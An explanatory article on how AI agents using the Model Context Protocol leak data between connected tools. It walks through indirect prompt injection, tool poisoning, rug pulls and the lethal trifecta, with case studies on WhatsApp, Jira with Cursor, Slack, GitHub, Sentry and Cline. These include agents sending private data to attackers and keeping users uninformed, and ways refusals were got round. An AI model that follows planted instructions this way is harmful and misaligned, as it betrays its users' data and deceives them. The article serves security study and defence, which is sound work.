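# How AI agents leak data between separately connected tools

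## How separately installed tools come to share data through one agent

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. A tool may search the web, read a file, query a database or send a message, and many tools act through the user's accounts. People often connect several services to one agent. This creates a security problem even when each service works as its makers intended. Text that arrives through one service can lead the agent to fetch private data from a second and send it out through a third, and the attacker needs no password. Proposed defences range from inspecting each tool before installation to enforcing rules on where data may go.

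Many of these connections now run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, the makers of a service write one program that any compatible AI application can use. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the protocol as the de facto standard in its field. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

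### Hosts, servers and the model between them

The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It runs the agent and holds its connections. A server is a program that offers one service's tools to the host, and despite the name it often runs on the user's own computer. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that manages only that connection.

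This layout keeps servers apart. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The conversation stays with the host, and a server gets only what the host sends it. An older feature came closer to direct sharing, because a server could ask the host's model to generate text using context from all connected servers. The maintainers have deprecated that option, according to the July 2026 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

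Data still crosses between servers, even in an ordinary task. Suppose a small software firm's agent has three servers. The first connects to a public issue tracker, where anyone with a free account can report a fault. The second opens a store of client files, with contracts, fees and contact details. The third has a single tool, which sends email from the firm's address. A staff member asks the agent to read the newest issue, look up what support the client who reported it has paid for, and email that client to confirm receipt. Under the current version of the protocol, which Model Context Protocol (2026) documents step by step, the task runs as follows.

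1. The host sends each server a request for its list of tools. Each server answers with the tools' names, the arguments they accept, and a tool description for each: text, supplied by the server, that tells the model what the tool does and when to use it.
2. The host merges the three lists into one registry and puts it in front of the model, along with the user's request.
3. The model chooses the tracker's reading tool and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The host passes the call to the tracker's server.
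4. The server returns the issue as tool output, in this case plain text. Marlow Dental, a client, reports that its invoices print without a date. The host adds this text to the conversation.
5. The model writes a second call, to the file store, with "Marlow Dental" as an argument. The store returns a contract that promises a reply within one working day, and the address of a contact.
6. The model writes a third call, to the email tool, with that address as the recipient and the promised reply time in the message.

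The client's name went from the tracker to the file store, and the contract terms from the file store to the email server. The model read each value in one tool's output and wrote it into the next tool's arguments, without any server contacting another.

The protocol's designers rely on the model to carry data between tool calls. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so a server that has to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier, or handle, to pass back later. The maintainers write that "the model can see the handle and thread it between tools". They had state within one server in mind, but nothing limits the mechanism to one server. Although the architecture makes the host responsible for interactions between servers, the protocol does not specify how a host manages the text it collects, so the makers of each host decide whether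 to check what passes from, for example, a file store to an email tool. The NSA warns in its guidance that servers with no direct connection to each other can still receive information that the client side shares freely.

### The same task with a planted issue

Suppose that the newest issue comes instead from an outsider who opened an account that morning. It begins with a believable fault report. Lower down stands a passage meant for any AI agent that might read it, worded as if it were part of the firm's procedure for handling issues. It calls for the file of a different client and for a reply to an address that the outsider controls. The member of staff makes the same request as before. If the model goes along with the passage, the calls look like this:

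| Call | Ordinary issue | Planted issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the newest issue | Marlow Dental's fault report | A fault report with the outsider's instructions |
| Read a client file | Marlow Dental's support terms | Another client's contract and fees |
| Send an email | Confirmation to Marlow Dental | The contract and fees, to the outsider |

Both columns show the same sequence of tools, and only the arguments differ. The tracker returned an issue, the file store answered a request with valid credentials, and the email server sent a well-formed message for a user allowed to send email. Banning any transfer of text from the client files into an email would stop the theft, but also the legitimate task.

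In this theft, the tracker is an untrusted source, meaning a tool whose output can contain an outsider's text. The file store is a private-data tool, and the email tool is an outbound tool, also called a sink. A possible route from an untrusted source through a private-data tool to a sink is called a toxic flow, and some scanners look for such routes before any attack has happened.

The planted passage is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent finds instructions in content it reads and follows them as if the user had given them. The idea is older than MCP. The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated the indirect kind on applications built around language models, in one case with an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*,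 David C gives the example of a recruiter's CV-scoring system that receives a candidate's CV containing hidden instructions to approve it.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data to the database through separate routes, so that anything received as data never runs. A language model has no separate route for data. Tool descriptions, the user's request and the text of an issue all enter its context, the single body of text from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of that text as data and train the model to give it less weight, which makes the model less likely to obey instructions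 in it but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

Sources disagree about how much of this is MCP's fault. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) attributes indirect injection to how the protocol routes information, since MCP puts tool descriptions and outputs in the same context as the instructions that govern the agent. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, argues that the weakness exists whenever a model has tools and may read untrusted text, whatever the protocol. Willison's view fits the history better, since he was already writing about data theft through ChatGPT's plugins in May 2023, a year and a half before MCP appeared. MCP did change who makes the connections. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that linking two business systems used to require engineers who read the specifications and reviewed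 the security. Now a product manager can connect a data warehouse, two issue trackers, email and a support desk for everyday convenience, and nobody traces how data moves among them.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term in 1988 with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write in its home directory, which also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission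 to write there.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. The firm's agent is in a similar position. It holds the staff member's access to client files and email, and an outsider with access to neither can write an issue that leads the agent to use both. The email server can confirm whose credentials came with the call, but it cannot determine that an outsider's text prompted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces this difficulty through a similar case, in which a message in an inbox of invoices sets off a payment.

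Hardy's remedy was to require a program to present a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file then cannot point the compiler at it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that such remedies do not work for language models without changes, because they assume a deputy that can reliably tell instructions from data. The paper concludes that no security argument should depend on the deputy behaving correctly. David C likewise calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what the surrounding system lets them do. Both positions allow for a defence but place it outside the model.

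Writers on MCP sometimes use "confused deputy" in a narrower sense. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, applies the term to proxy servers that present one login identity for many clients, so an attacker can reuse consent given once. This flaw is in how logins are handled and involves no planted text.

### Willison's three conditions

The best-known test for whether an agent is open to this kind of theft comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three capabilities:

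- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, through any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

A single server can meet all three conditions, so the number of connected servers is a poor guide to the danger. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had read. At the software firm, the three servers meet the conditions together, each providing one capability. If the firm had installed a full mailbox server instead of a send-only tool, that server would have met all three by itself, because strangers can write to an inbox, the inbox is private, and the server sends mail.

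The third condition, a way to send data out, is the easiest to overlook. An email tool obviously meets it, but so does any tool that makes a web request, loads an image from an address the model has written, or shows the user a link to click. Willison observes that when researchers found such leaks in finished products, the vendors usually closed the outbound route. No vendor can do this for someone who combines tools from several makers. The protocol's maintainers took up Willison's test in March 2026 in Model Context Protocol (2026), which discussed proposals for labelling tools by trust and sensitivity and noted that a tool's real risk depends on how such properties interact in a given session.

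An agent that meets all three conditions leaks data only if the model also follows the planted instructions, and models do not respond the same way every time. An agent without an outbound tool cannot send the client files to anyone, but a planted issue might still lead it to alter or delete them.

### Two ways in

The malicious instructions can come from the maker of a server or from an outsider with no access to any of the servers. In the first case, the user installs a malicious server whose tool descriptions contain the instructions, a technique known as tool poisoning. It works because the host gives the model every server's descriptions together, so text from one server can affect how the model uses another server's tools. The protocol's maintainers present the benign version of this influence as a strength. In a travel-planning example from Model Context Protocol, a prompt template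 from the travel server can lead the model to call a tool on the weather server.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool can change how an agent uses another tool. For one experiment in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the company connected Cursor to a legitimate email server and to a malicious server that appeared to offer only a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false instructions about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the agent addressed it to the attacker, even though the user had named someone else. The user didn't have to use the adding tool for the attack to work, because its description was in the agent's context from the start. Within days, the company used the same approach to take messages from a WhatsApp account.

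A malicious server can also plant instructions in what its tools return, and Errico and colleagues built a working example. A server that runs on the user's own machine may not need the agent. Errico and colleagues note that common hosts run local servers without a sandbox and with the user's full permissions, so the server can read the user's files directly. A remote server has no such access, so its operator must go through the agent to reach data held by other services.

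In the second case, none of the servers is malicious. The attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent will read, such as the planted issue at the software firm, a support ticket, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The malicious text enters the context only when the agent opens the item. Inspecting the server's code and tool descriptions would not reveal the text, because it is in the tracker's data.

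## The WhatsApp demonstrations of April 2025

Invariant Labs attacked an agent connected to a WhatsApp account in two ways, through a malicious server and through text from an outsider. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer describe the work in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which they published on 7 April and extended two days later with a second experiment.

Both experiments used a legitimate WhatsApp server, which its developer had released a week earlier as an open-source project. It lets an agent search messages and contacts, list chats and send messages. In the launch post, *Show HN* (2025), the developer assured users that their messages stay in a database on their own machine and reach a model only if they allow it, so "you maintain full control and privacy". Neither experiment needed a bug in this server. By contrast, OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) records missing authentication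 in a WhatsApp server.

### A fact tool that changed after approval

In the first experiment, the user connects the agent to the WhatsApp server and to a server the attacker controls. The attacker's server offers a single tool, which returns a random fact of the day. The theft takes five steps.

1. On its first launch, the attacker's server supplies a harmless one-line description of the fact tool, and the user approves it.
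2. On its second launch, the server supplies a different description under the same tool name. The new text contains instructions about WhatsApp's send function.
3. The agent lists the user's chats through the WhatsApp server, for some ordinary reason, and the result enters its context.
4. The user asks the agent to send someone a message. The agent calls the genuine send function, but it enters the attacker's phone number as the recipient and adds the list of chats to the message.
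5. The user confirms the call, and the WhatsApp server sends the message.

The poisoned description contained a false technical reason for the new recipient and a claim that the system required the chat data. It also included a warning that failures would follow if the agent did not comply, and an instruction not to bother the user about it.

The change in step 2 is called a rug pull, in which a server alters its tool descriptions or behaviour after the user has approved it. This works because, as *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, explains, hosts often tie approval to a tool's name or to the current session and do not check the full definition again before each call. If the name stays the same, the host does not ask the user to approve the change. Invariant Labs triggered the change on the second launch, but noted that an attacker could also switch the text on only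 briefly, or only for chosen users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

The host never prompts the user about the poisoned text. The user approved the harmless description at installation, and the confirmation before each call covers only the tools that the agent calls, which don't include the fact tool. As in the company's earlier email experiment, the description influences the agent just by being in its context, and the visible record of the session lists only WhatsApp's tools. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for studying attacks on MCP, classifies the rug pull as a single-tool attack, but Invariant Labs had combined it with an attack that crosses between servers.

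Sandboxing, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, would not have helped. The attacker's server only has to answer the host's request for a list of tools. It reads no files and has no contact with the WhatsApp server or the stolen messages. Sandboxing the WhatsApp server would do little either, because that server has to reach WhatsApp to work. *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), in which the container software company Docker retells the attack, says network controls can keep the WhatsApp server from contacting unauthorised phone numbers. But a phone number is not a network address, and messages to a friend and to the attacker both go to WhatsApp's own servers. A filter can tell them apart only by reading the arguments of the call. Docker's gateway product can also run custom checks on calls, and such a filter would have to be one of those checks.

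WhatsApp's encryption does not prevent the theft, for a similar reason. Only the devices of the people in a chat can decrypt its messages, and the WhatsApp MCP server is in effect one of those devices. According to the copy of its documentation on Claude Marketplaces, the server connects to the user's personal account through the interface behind WhatsApp Web, stores the messages locally, and passes them to the model when the agent requests them. The agent therefore works with readable text, and it sends the stolen chats as an ordinary WhatsApp message, which the attacker can read as the recipient. The server meets all three of Willison's conditions on its own, and the documentation now warns that it is subject to the lethal trifecta.

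### What the confirmation window showed

At the time, Cursor and Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, so the user had a chance to stop the theft. Invariant Labs published a screenshot of Cursor's confirmation window for the call that sent the data. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, which is hard to check for someone who picks names from a contact list. The message looked like a short greeting because the stolen data was on the same line, far to the right of the visible area, and Cursor hid the horizontal scrollbar that would have shown that there was more text. The user had also just asked the agent to send a message, so they expected a request for permission to send one.

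Cursor had hidden even more in an experiment the company published on 1 April. The description of a tool for adding numbers led the agent to read files containing credentials and private keys and pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. The confirmation window left out the stolen key even in its expanded view.

Willison advised the makers of hosts to stop hiding scrollbars. He also pointed out that planted instructions can tell the model to encode the data first. Displaying the whole message prevents data from being hidden off-screen, but if the data is encoded, the user sees only a meaningless string and may not recognise what is being sent.

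Invariant Labs called the attack "largely invisible to the user". The company based this judgement on the design of the window, not on tests with users like those in studies of approval prompts. A careful person could have noticed the unfamiliar number and refused.

### A single incoming message

For the second experiment, the researchers removed the malicious server. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number, and sent one WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent next listed the user's chats, the results included that message. The theft then resembled the first one. The user asked the agent to send something, and the agent changed the recipient and attached private data. In the test with Cursor, the agent leaked the phone numbers of the user's contacts but not the contents of the chats. Willison raised the same possibility on the day the company added this experiment.

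The incoming message was harder to get right than the tool description. The text from the fact tool did not work as a chat message, so the researchers made it look as if the record of an ordinary message had ended and something else had begun. They compare this to the early days of SQL injection, when attackers also had to fit their input to the surrounding command.

The researchers hypothesize that models may give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions. Developers train some models to rank instructions by their source, called an instruction hierarchy, and tool outputs may rank lower in it. The researchers add that outputs are less prominent in the context, so a model is less likely to follow them exactly. The experiment does not test either explanation, because the two texts differed in wording, format and position. Even if the hypothesis is right, the second route has advantages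 for an attacker, who doesn't need anyone to install anything and can make up for a lower success rate by messaging more people.

Both experiments show that the attack can work, but not how often. Invariant Labs did not report success rates or the number of attempts. All the results it showed came from Cursor, although it named Claude Desktop as another possible host. It did not identify the models, which would have dated from early 2025 or before.

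The amount of stolen data is also easy to overstate. Invariant Labs wrote that it could take the user's "entire WhatsApp chat history when in context". That condition applies because the poisoned description asked for the result of an earlier call that listed the chats. If the agent had fetched nothing, it had no history to leak. Docker's retelling describes months of conversations and adds recent communications to the data taken through the incoming message, for which Invariant Labs reported only contacts.

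### Later tests of the same techniques

Invariant Labs' *MCP Tool Poisoning Experiments* (2025) describes the fact-tool attack, and the company released the code so that others could repeat it. Two weeks after the WhatsApp post, another security company, Trail of Bits, demonstrated a version that did not depend on an earlier tool call. In its *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), a poisoned tool description directs the model to forward the conversation so far once the user types a common phrase, such as a thank-you. The conversation is always in the context, so the attacker does not have to wait for the agent to fetch anything. An attacker can also have valuable data trigger the forwarding, such as text that matches the pattern of an access key.

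Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, came closer to a replication across hosts. In November 2025 they connected seven hosts to malicious servers and tried four poisoned tools on each. One was a lightly altered copy of the adding tool that requests private files, though they did not repeat the WhatsApp attack. They also rated how much of a tool call's arguments each host let the user see.

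| Host | Model | Theft of private files by the adding tool | Visibility of arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partial |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partly blocked | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | Succeeded | Low |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Blocked | High |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partial |
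| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly blocked | Partial |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partly blocked | Low |

Cursor was the only host on which all four attacks succeeded. Claude Desktop blocked three and partly blocked the fourth, a tool that tried to log everything the user did. Huang and colleagues attribute the three blocked file thefts to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a user who switched to another model might lose the protection. Yet Claude Code ran the same model and blocked the theft only partly, so either the host made a difference or the outcome varies between runs. We can't tell which without success rates. Cursor's failure is also hard to explain, because Cursor was choosing among several models. Seven months after the first demonstrations, a widely used host still passed private files to a tool that was supposed to add two numbers.

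*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security company Imperva, describes new versions of the single-message attack. Imperva tested OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people use through messaging apps, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model. The model did not follow an instruction hidden in an image to download and run a program, but it did follow a similar instruction placed in the name on a shared contact card or in the label of a shared location. The messaging app displayed only the beginning of a long contact name, so the victim would not see the rest before passing the card to the assistant.

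The weakness resembled the one Invariant Labs had exploited. OpenClaw inserted the contact's name directly into the model's input between two marker characters, and the name could contain those same characters. Imperva suspects the image failed because developers had trained the model more against that well-known trick than against unusual objects. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw's developers moved names and labels into a separate, structured channel for untrusted data. Imperva saw similar patterns in other assistants.

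A phone notification can serve the same purpose. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), an attacker could send a message through WhatsApp, Slack or SMS and take control of Google's Gemini voice assistant when the user asked it to read out notifications. Google had already added a check that the user had agreed to an action. The researchers got around it by having the assistant ask for permission in a form the user would not notice, so that a "yes" to a harmless question counted as consent to something else. As with the off-screen text in Cursor's window, the user gives a real confirmation without seeing what it covers. Google confirmed in November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks.

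### Changed descriptions and hidden arguments in 2026

Willison thought the rug pull was the preventable part of the WhatsApp attack. Hosts could show users each tool description at installation and alert them if it changed. Invariant Labs had also advised hosts to store a hash of each description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and to check the current description against it before running the tool.

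Hosts have been slow to do this. *MCP-38* stated in March 2026 that current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. A vendor's article, Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026), cites a July 2026 study in which none of eight techniques for concealing a change triggered a new approval request. Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again if anyone edits the configuration entry that starts a server, even by a single space, as Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval* explains. This check would not have stopped the fact tool, because its entry stayed the same while the server returned different text.

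Cursor also doesn't reliably load new descriptions while it is running. The advice in the forum thread *MCP Server doesn't update* is to quit the program fully and reopen it. This loading problem delays a rug pull, but it doesn't affect a server that waits until its second launch to change its description.

Some gateways, which are proxies between hosts and servers, watch for changes to tool descriptions. The mcpproxy documentation page *MCPX_QUARANTINE_TOOL_CHANGED* describes a proxy that hashes each description at approval, checks it again on every reconnection, and blocks an altered tool until the user approves the new version. MintMCP's *Tool change notifications* describes a product that instead notifies administrators, who can review the new text. Either check would have flagged the fact tool at its second launch, but neither would detect the single-message attack, because no description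 changes in it.

The confirmation window has not steadily improved either. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source hosts and development kits had no approval step by default. Cursor kept its window, but for part of the summer of 2026 the window showed less than it had during the WhatsApp experiments. In *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users complained that the window named the tool but left out all of its arguments. In the WhatsApp attack, such a window would have hidden even the attacker's phone number. A staff member reproduced the fault and confirmed that users could not review the input before approving a call. One user reported that a test build of 7 August showed the arguments again.

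In the meantime, the staff member recommended having the agent state the exact arguments in the chat before each call. This may catch an honest mistake, but it is a weak check against planted instructions because the user is relying on the agent that those instructions have misled. In the WhatsApp experiments, the planted instructions included an order to keep the user uninformed.

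## Other chains that crossed from one connected service to another

In the WhatsApp attacks, one server supplied both the private data and the means of sending it out. Other researchers have built chains that take data from one service and send it out through another. In 2026, attackers used planted text against agents in everyday use.

### A weather server that asked for a bank balance

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) set out to show how little skill such a chain takes. They copied the sample weather server that Anthropic had published to teach beginners and added fewer than 25 lines of code. The altered server still returned real forecasts.

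Some of the new lines created a tool that sends whatever the model gives it to an address at webhook.site, a free service that displays incoming web requests. The rest created a prompt template for personalised weather advice. A prompt template is a ready-made request that a server supplies and the user selects. This one's numbered steps had the model check the user's bank balance, supposedly to decide between recommending a taxi and public transport, and then send the data away, supposedly to improve the service.

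To demonstrate the theft, Croce and South loaded the server into Claude Desktop alongside a server for the British bank Monzo that was connected to one author's own account.

1. The user selects the weather template.
2. The agent finds the balance tool among the bank server's tools and calls it.
3. The bank server returns the real balance, £1,469.36.
4. The agent calls the weather server's new tool, with the balance, the user's location and the time as arguments.
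5. The tool posts all three to the public address, where the attacker can read them.

The set-up took under two hours and cost nothing. Croce and South did not need their own server, and they created the public address in about a second without an account.

Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent the balance out. An author of the paper answered these prompts, knowing what the server would do. The experiment therefore shows that the model would carry out the steps, but not that an ordinary user would approve them. Croce and South assumed that users would accept the prompts because each one looked like part of the weather advice. They concede that a cautious user might ask why a weather service needs to send anything to webhook.site.

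The attack also requires the target to have a bank server already installed and to have logged in recently, because Monzo's token expires after 30 hours. The user must select the template too, whereas the poisoned fact tool in the WhatsApp attack worked without anyone using it. However, because the user selects the template, the attacker's text reaches the model as something the user asked for, so there is less to mark it as suspicious. Anyone else who finds or guesses the public address can also read the stolen data.

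Croce and South claim that installing any server gives it access to the data of all the others through the agent. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the user had to approve both reading the data and sending it. Those approvals depended on the host, since the protocol's documentation recommends confirmation prompts but doesn't enforce them. A host that skipped them would have run the same chain without asking the user. Croce and South report no fix. They propose that servers declare at installation which other services they need to interact with, and that users be able to mark a server as sensitive and restrict what can interact with it.

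### From a support email to a developer's credentials

The next chain works without a malicious server. Many companies use Zendesk for customer emails and Jira to track their developers' work, and automatically copy support requests from Zendesk to Jira. An outsider can therefore put text in a Jira ticket by emailing the support address. If a developer has connected Jira to Cursor and asks Cursor's agent to deal with the ticket, that text enters the agent's context.

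Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity tested what could happen next and published the results in August 2025 as part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. In the first test, Cursor was in auto-run mode, so it called tools without asking for approval. When a ticket requested the API keys in the developer's code repository, the agent refused on security grounds. Simakov then replaced "API keys" with the name of a fruit, and the agent found and leaked a login token stored in the code.

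The agent could leak the token by writing it in a comment on the Jira ticket. The comment may then travel back to the outsider if the company synchronises Jira and Zendesk in both directions. The agent could also make a web request to the attacker's site with the token in the address.

The second test targeted files outside the repository. Simakov put dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service in their usual folder and switched on Cursor's protection for external files, but the agent could still read them. The model refused several tickets before complying with one that encoded its instructions and described the credentials only by fragments of their location and content, as if they were clues to a fault. The agent found the credentials and prepared a web request containing them. This time Simakov had turned auto-run off as a precaution, so the request waited for approval. Zenity's headline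 result, a ticket that steals secrets, therefore holds in full for the repository token but not for the cloud credentials, which the agent found but did not send.

Zenity calls the attack "0click", although the developer has to ask the agent to work on the ticket. With auto-run on, no later step requires a click. The model's refusals show some resistance, but they are only a small setback for an attacker, because anyone who can email the support address can try again with different wording.

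Zenity reported the problem to Cursor's developers on 27 June 2025. They replied three days later that it was a known issue, and advised users to review each server before installing it, connect only servers that access trusted content, and list sensitive files in a .cursorignore file. A user who reviewed the Jira server would have found nothing wrong. The advice about trusted content is better but hard to follow, because a developer may think of Jira as an internal system and not know that a colleague has linked it to the support inbox. Zenity also recommends the ignore file, but only as a best-effort measure.

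The agent also obtained the secrets through Cursor's built-in file access, and one of the two ways out for the data was Cursor's built-in ability to make web requests. A list of the developer's MCP servers would have shown only Jira. The security company Snyk (2025) later used the case to explain toxic flows and counted the agent's own abilities as part of the flow.

### Link previews as a way out of a private channel

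*Security Advisory*, from the AI security blog Embrace The Red, explains why data could leak through the Slack server that Anthropic published as a reference implementation, even if an administrator limited posting to one private channel. A company might set that limit to keep outsiders from reading what its agent posts.

When a message contains a link, Slack fetches the linked page to show a preview, which is called unfurling. An agent can write a link to an attacker's website and include private data in the address after the site's name. When Slack requests that address, it sends the data to the attacker's server. Nobody needs to click the link, and the attacker never sees the channel.

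The blog demonstrated this on two hosts. In Claude Desktop, the user asked the agent to summarise a document and post the summary for colleagues. Instructions in the document led the agent to read the latest message in a different Slack channel and append it to a link. When Slack fetched the link's preview, the blog's web server received the message. In Claude Code, the instructions were in a source file, written in characters that the model can read but people cannot see. The agent took an access key from a local settings file and sent it out through Slack in the same way.

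The second demonstration moved data from the user's files to Slack. According to the advisory, the data could also come from another MCP server or from the conversation, although neither demonstration did this. The technique does not depend on where the agent got the text, because the Slack server posts whatever the model writes. A firewall on the user's computer would be little help, since Slack's machines make the request to the attacker's site.

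A user who has restricted the agent to a private channel has good reason to let it post without asking, because the worst outcome seems to be an unwanted message among colleagues. The restriction can therefore make the leak more likely, since the user may stop checking the agent's posts.

Unlike the Jira chain, this one has a simple technical fix. Two lines in the server's posting functions turn off previews for links and media, and according to the blog, adding them stopped the previews. Anthropic did not add them. It received the report on 27 May 2025 and archived the server on 29 May, though according to the advisory it is unclear whether the report was the reason. The server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week. The advisory's inference from this, that tens of thousands of installations may be vulnerable, is a guess, because one installation can account for many downloads. Operators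 have to add the two lines themselves, and doing so only prevents leaks through previews.

### Crossing a boundary inside one service

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes the GitHub attack of May 2025, which Willison uses as a one-server example of the lethal trifecta. A user of Claude Desktop asks Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public repository. An issue written by an outsider leads the agent to publish details from the user's private repositories in a pull request. In the test, the agent leaked the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

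Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead of confirming each call. The user had permission to read and write in all the repositories, so every request was valid. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server alone, and recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session. A chain through Atlassian's server worked similarly. According to Willison, in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, an outsider files a support ticket, an employee's agent processes it with the employee's access, and the agent writes internal data back into the ticket.

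### Demonstrations from 2026

Several of the chains researchers published in 2026 end with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. Like a malicious local server, this code can find the data and send it out without the agent.

The security company LayerX built a chain that starts with a calendar event, described in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The user has connected Claude Desktop to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the local machine. The event contains instructions to download a program and build it. When the user asks the agent to check the latest events and "take care of it", the agent follows the instructions.

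LayerX did not disguise the task in the calendar event and relied on the user's request being vague. Someone who tells an assistant to take care of a calendar may want it to carry out the tasks listed there, so the model's mistake was failing to check who had written the task. LayerX says the attack required no confirmation and rated its severity 10 out of 10. Anthropic declined to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the company said the case falls outside its threat model, because the user must have installed both tools and allowed them to run without prompts. The two accounts are compatible, since a user who had switched prompts off, as Anthropic describes, would not be asked to confirm anything. LayerX counts more than 10,000 users with affected extensions, but only some of them will have both a calendar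 and a command-running tool with standing permission.

In June 2026, the security company Tenet showed that an attacker could reach agents through error reports. Many websites use a service called Sentry to collect reports when their code fails. For this purpose, the site's public code contains a credential that allows anyone to submit an error but not to read any. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes the chain:

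1. The attacker copies the credential from a website and submits a fake error, with a command presented as the recommended repair.
2. A developer asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to fix the errors in Sentry.
3. Sentry's MCP server returns the fake error among the real ones.
4. The agent runs the command, which installs the attacker's software with the developer's permissions.
5. That software can collect cloud keys, code-hosting tokens and the addresses of private repositories, and send them out.

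Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed credentials that would let an attacker submit a fake error, though some of them may have no agent that reads Sentry. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that Tenet got its test code to run through coding assistants at over 100 companies, one of them a technology firm in the Fortune 100. That is stronger evidence than the number of exposed credentials. Researchers usually attack their own accounts in laboratory tests, but Tenet's research included other companies' assistants.

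Forkast reports that agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet says Sentry's leadership acknowledged the report the same day but called the problem "technically not defensible" and declined to fix its cause. Sentry did add a filter that blocks one specific string from the test, but an attacker can get past such a filter by writing a different error.

Other demonstrations end in a direct leak of data. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes an attack on Amazon's AI code editor, Kiro. An attacker plants instructions in a project's files, and the leak begins when the user opens the project and sends the agent a message. Security Arsenal (2026) summarises a chain that the security company Check Point demonstrated in ChatGPT in September. An instruction planted in a conversation led the assistant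 to read the victim's connected Gmail account and pass data through a hidden channel to the attacker's ChatGPT account, while still answering the victim's questions normally.

### Incidents from 2026

Three cases from 2026 involved agents in real use and parties other than security researchers. One led to an unauthorised software release, one to a transfer of money, and one to a request for data that no agent is known to have answered. None is a confirmed theft of private data through several MCP servers.

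**Cline** is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. In December 2025, its developers set up a Claude agent on GitHub to sort incoming issues. The agent started whenever anyone opened an issue, read the title as part of its prompt, and could run commands without approval. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) worked out how an outsider could use an issue title to get the credentials for publishing Cline.

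A title that resembles an error message leads the agent to install a package that runs the attacker's code. The code cannot read the publishing tokens, because they belong to a separate job that builds a new version each night, but the two jobs share a file cache. The attacker fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk so that GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then puts altered files in their place. When the nightly job loads those files, it runs the attacker's code, which takes the tokens.

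Khan tried the first stage on a copy of the repository, and the agent complied every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several more messages, but received no substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline's developers removed the agent that day. They also tried to revoke the publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one.

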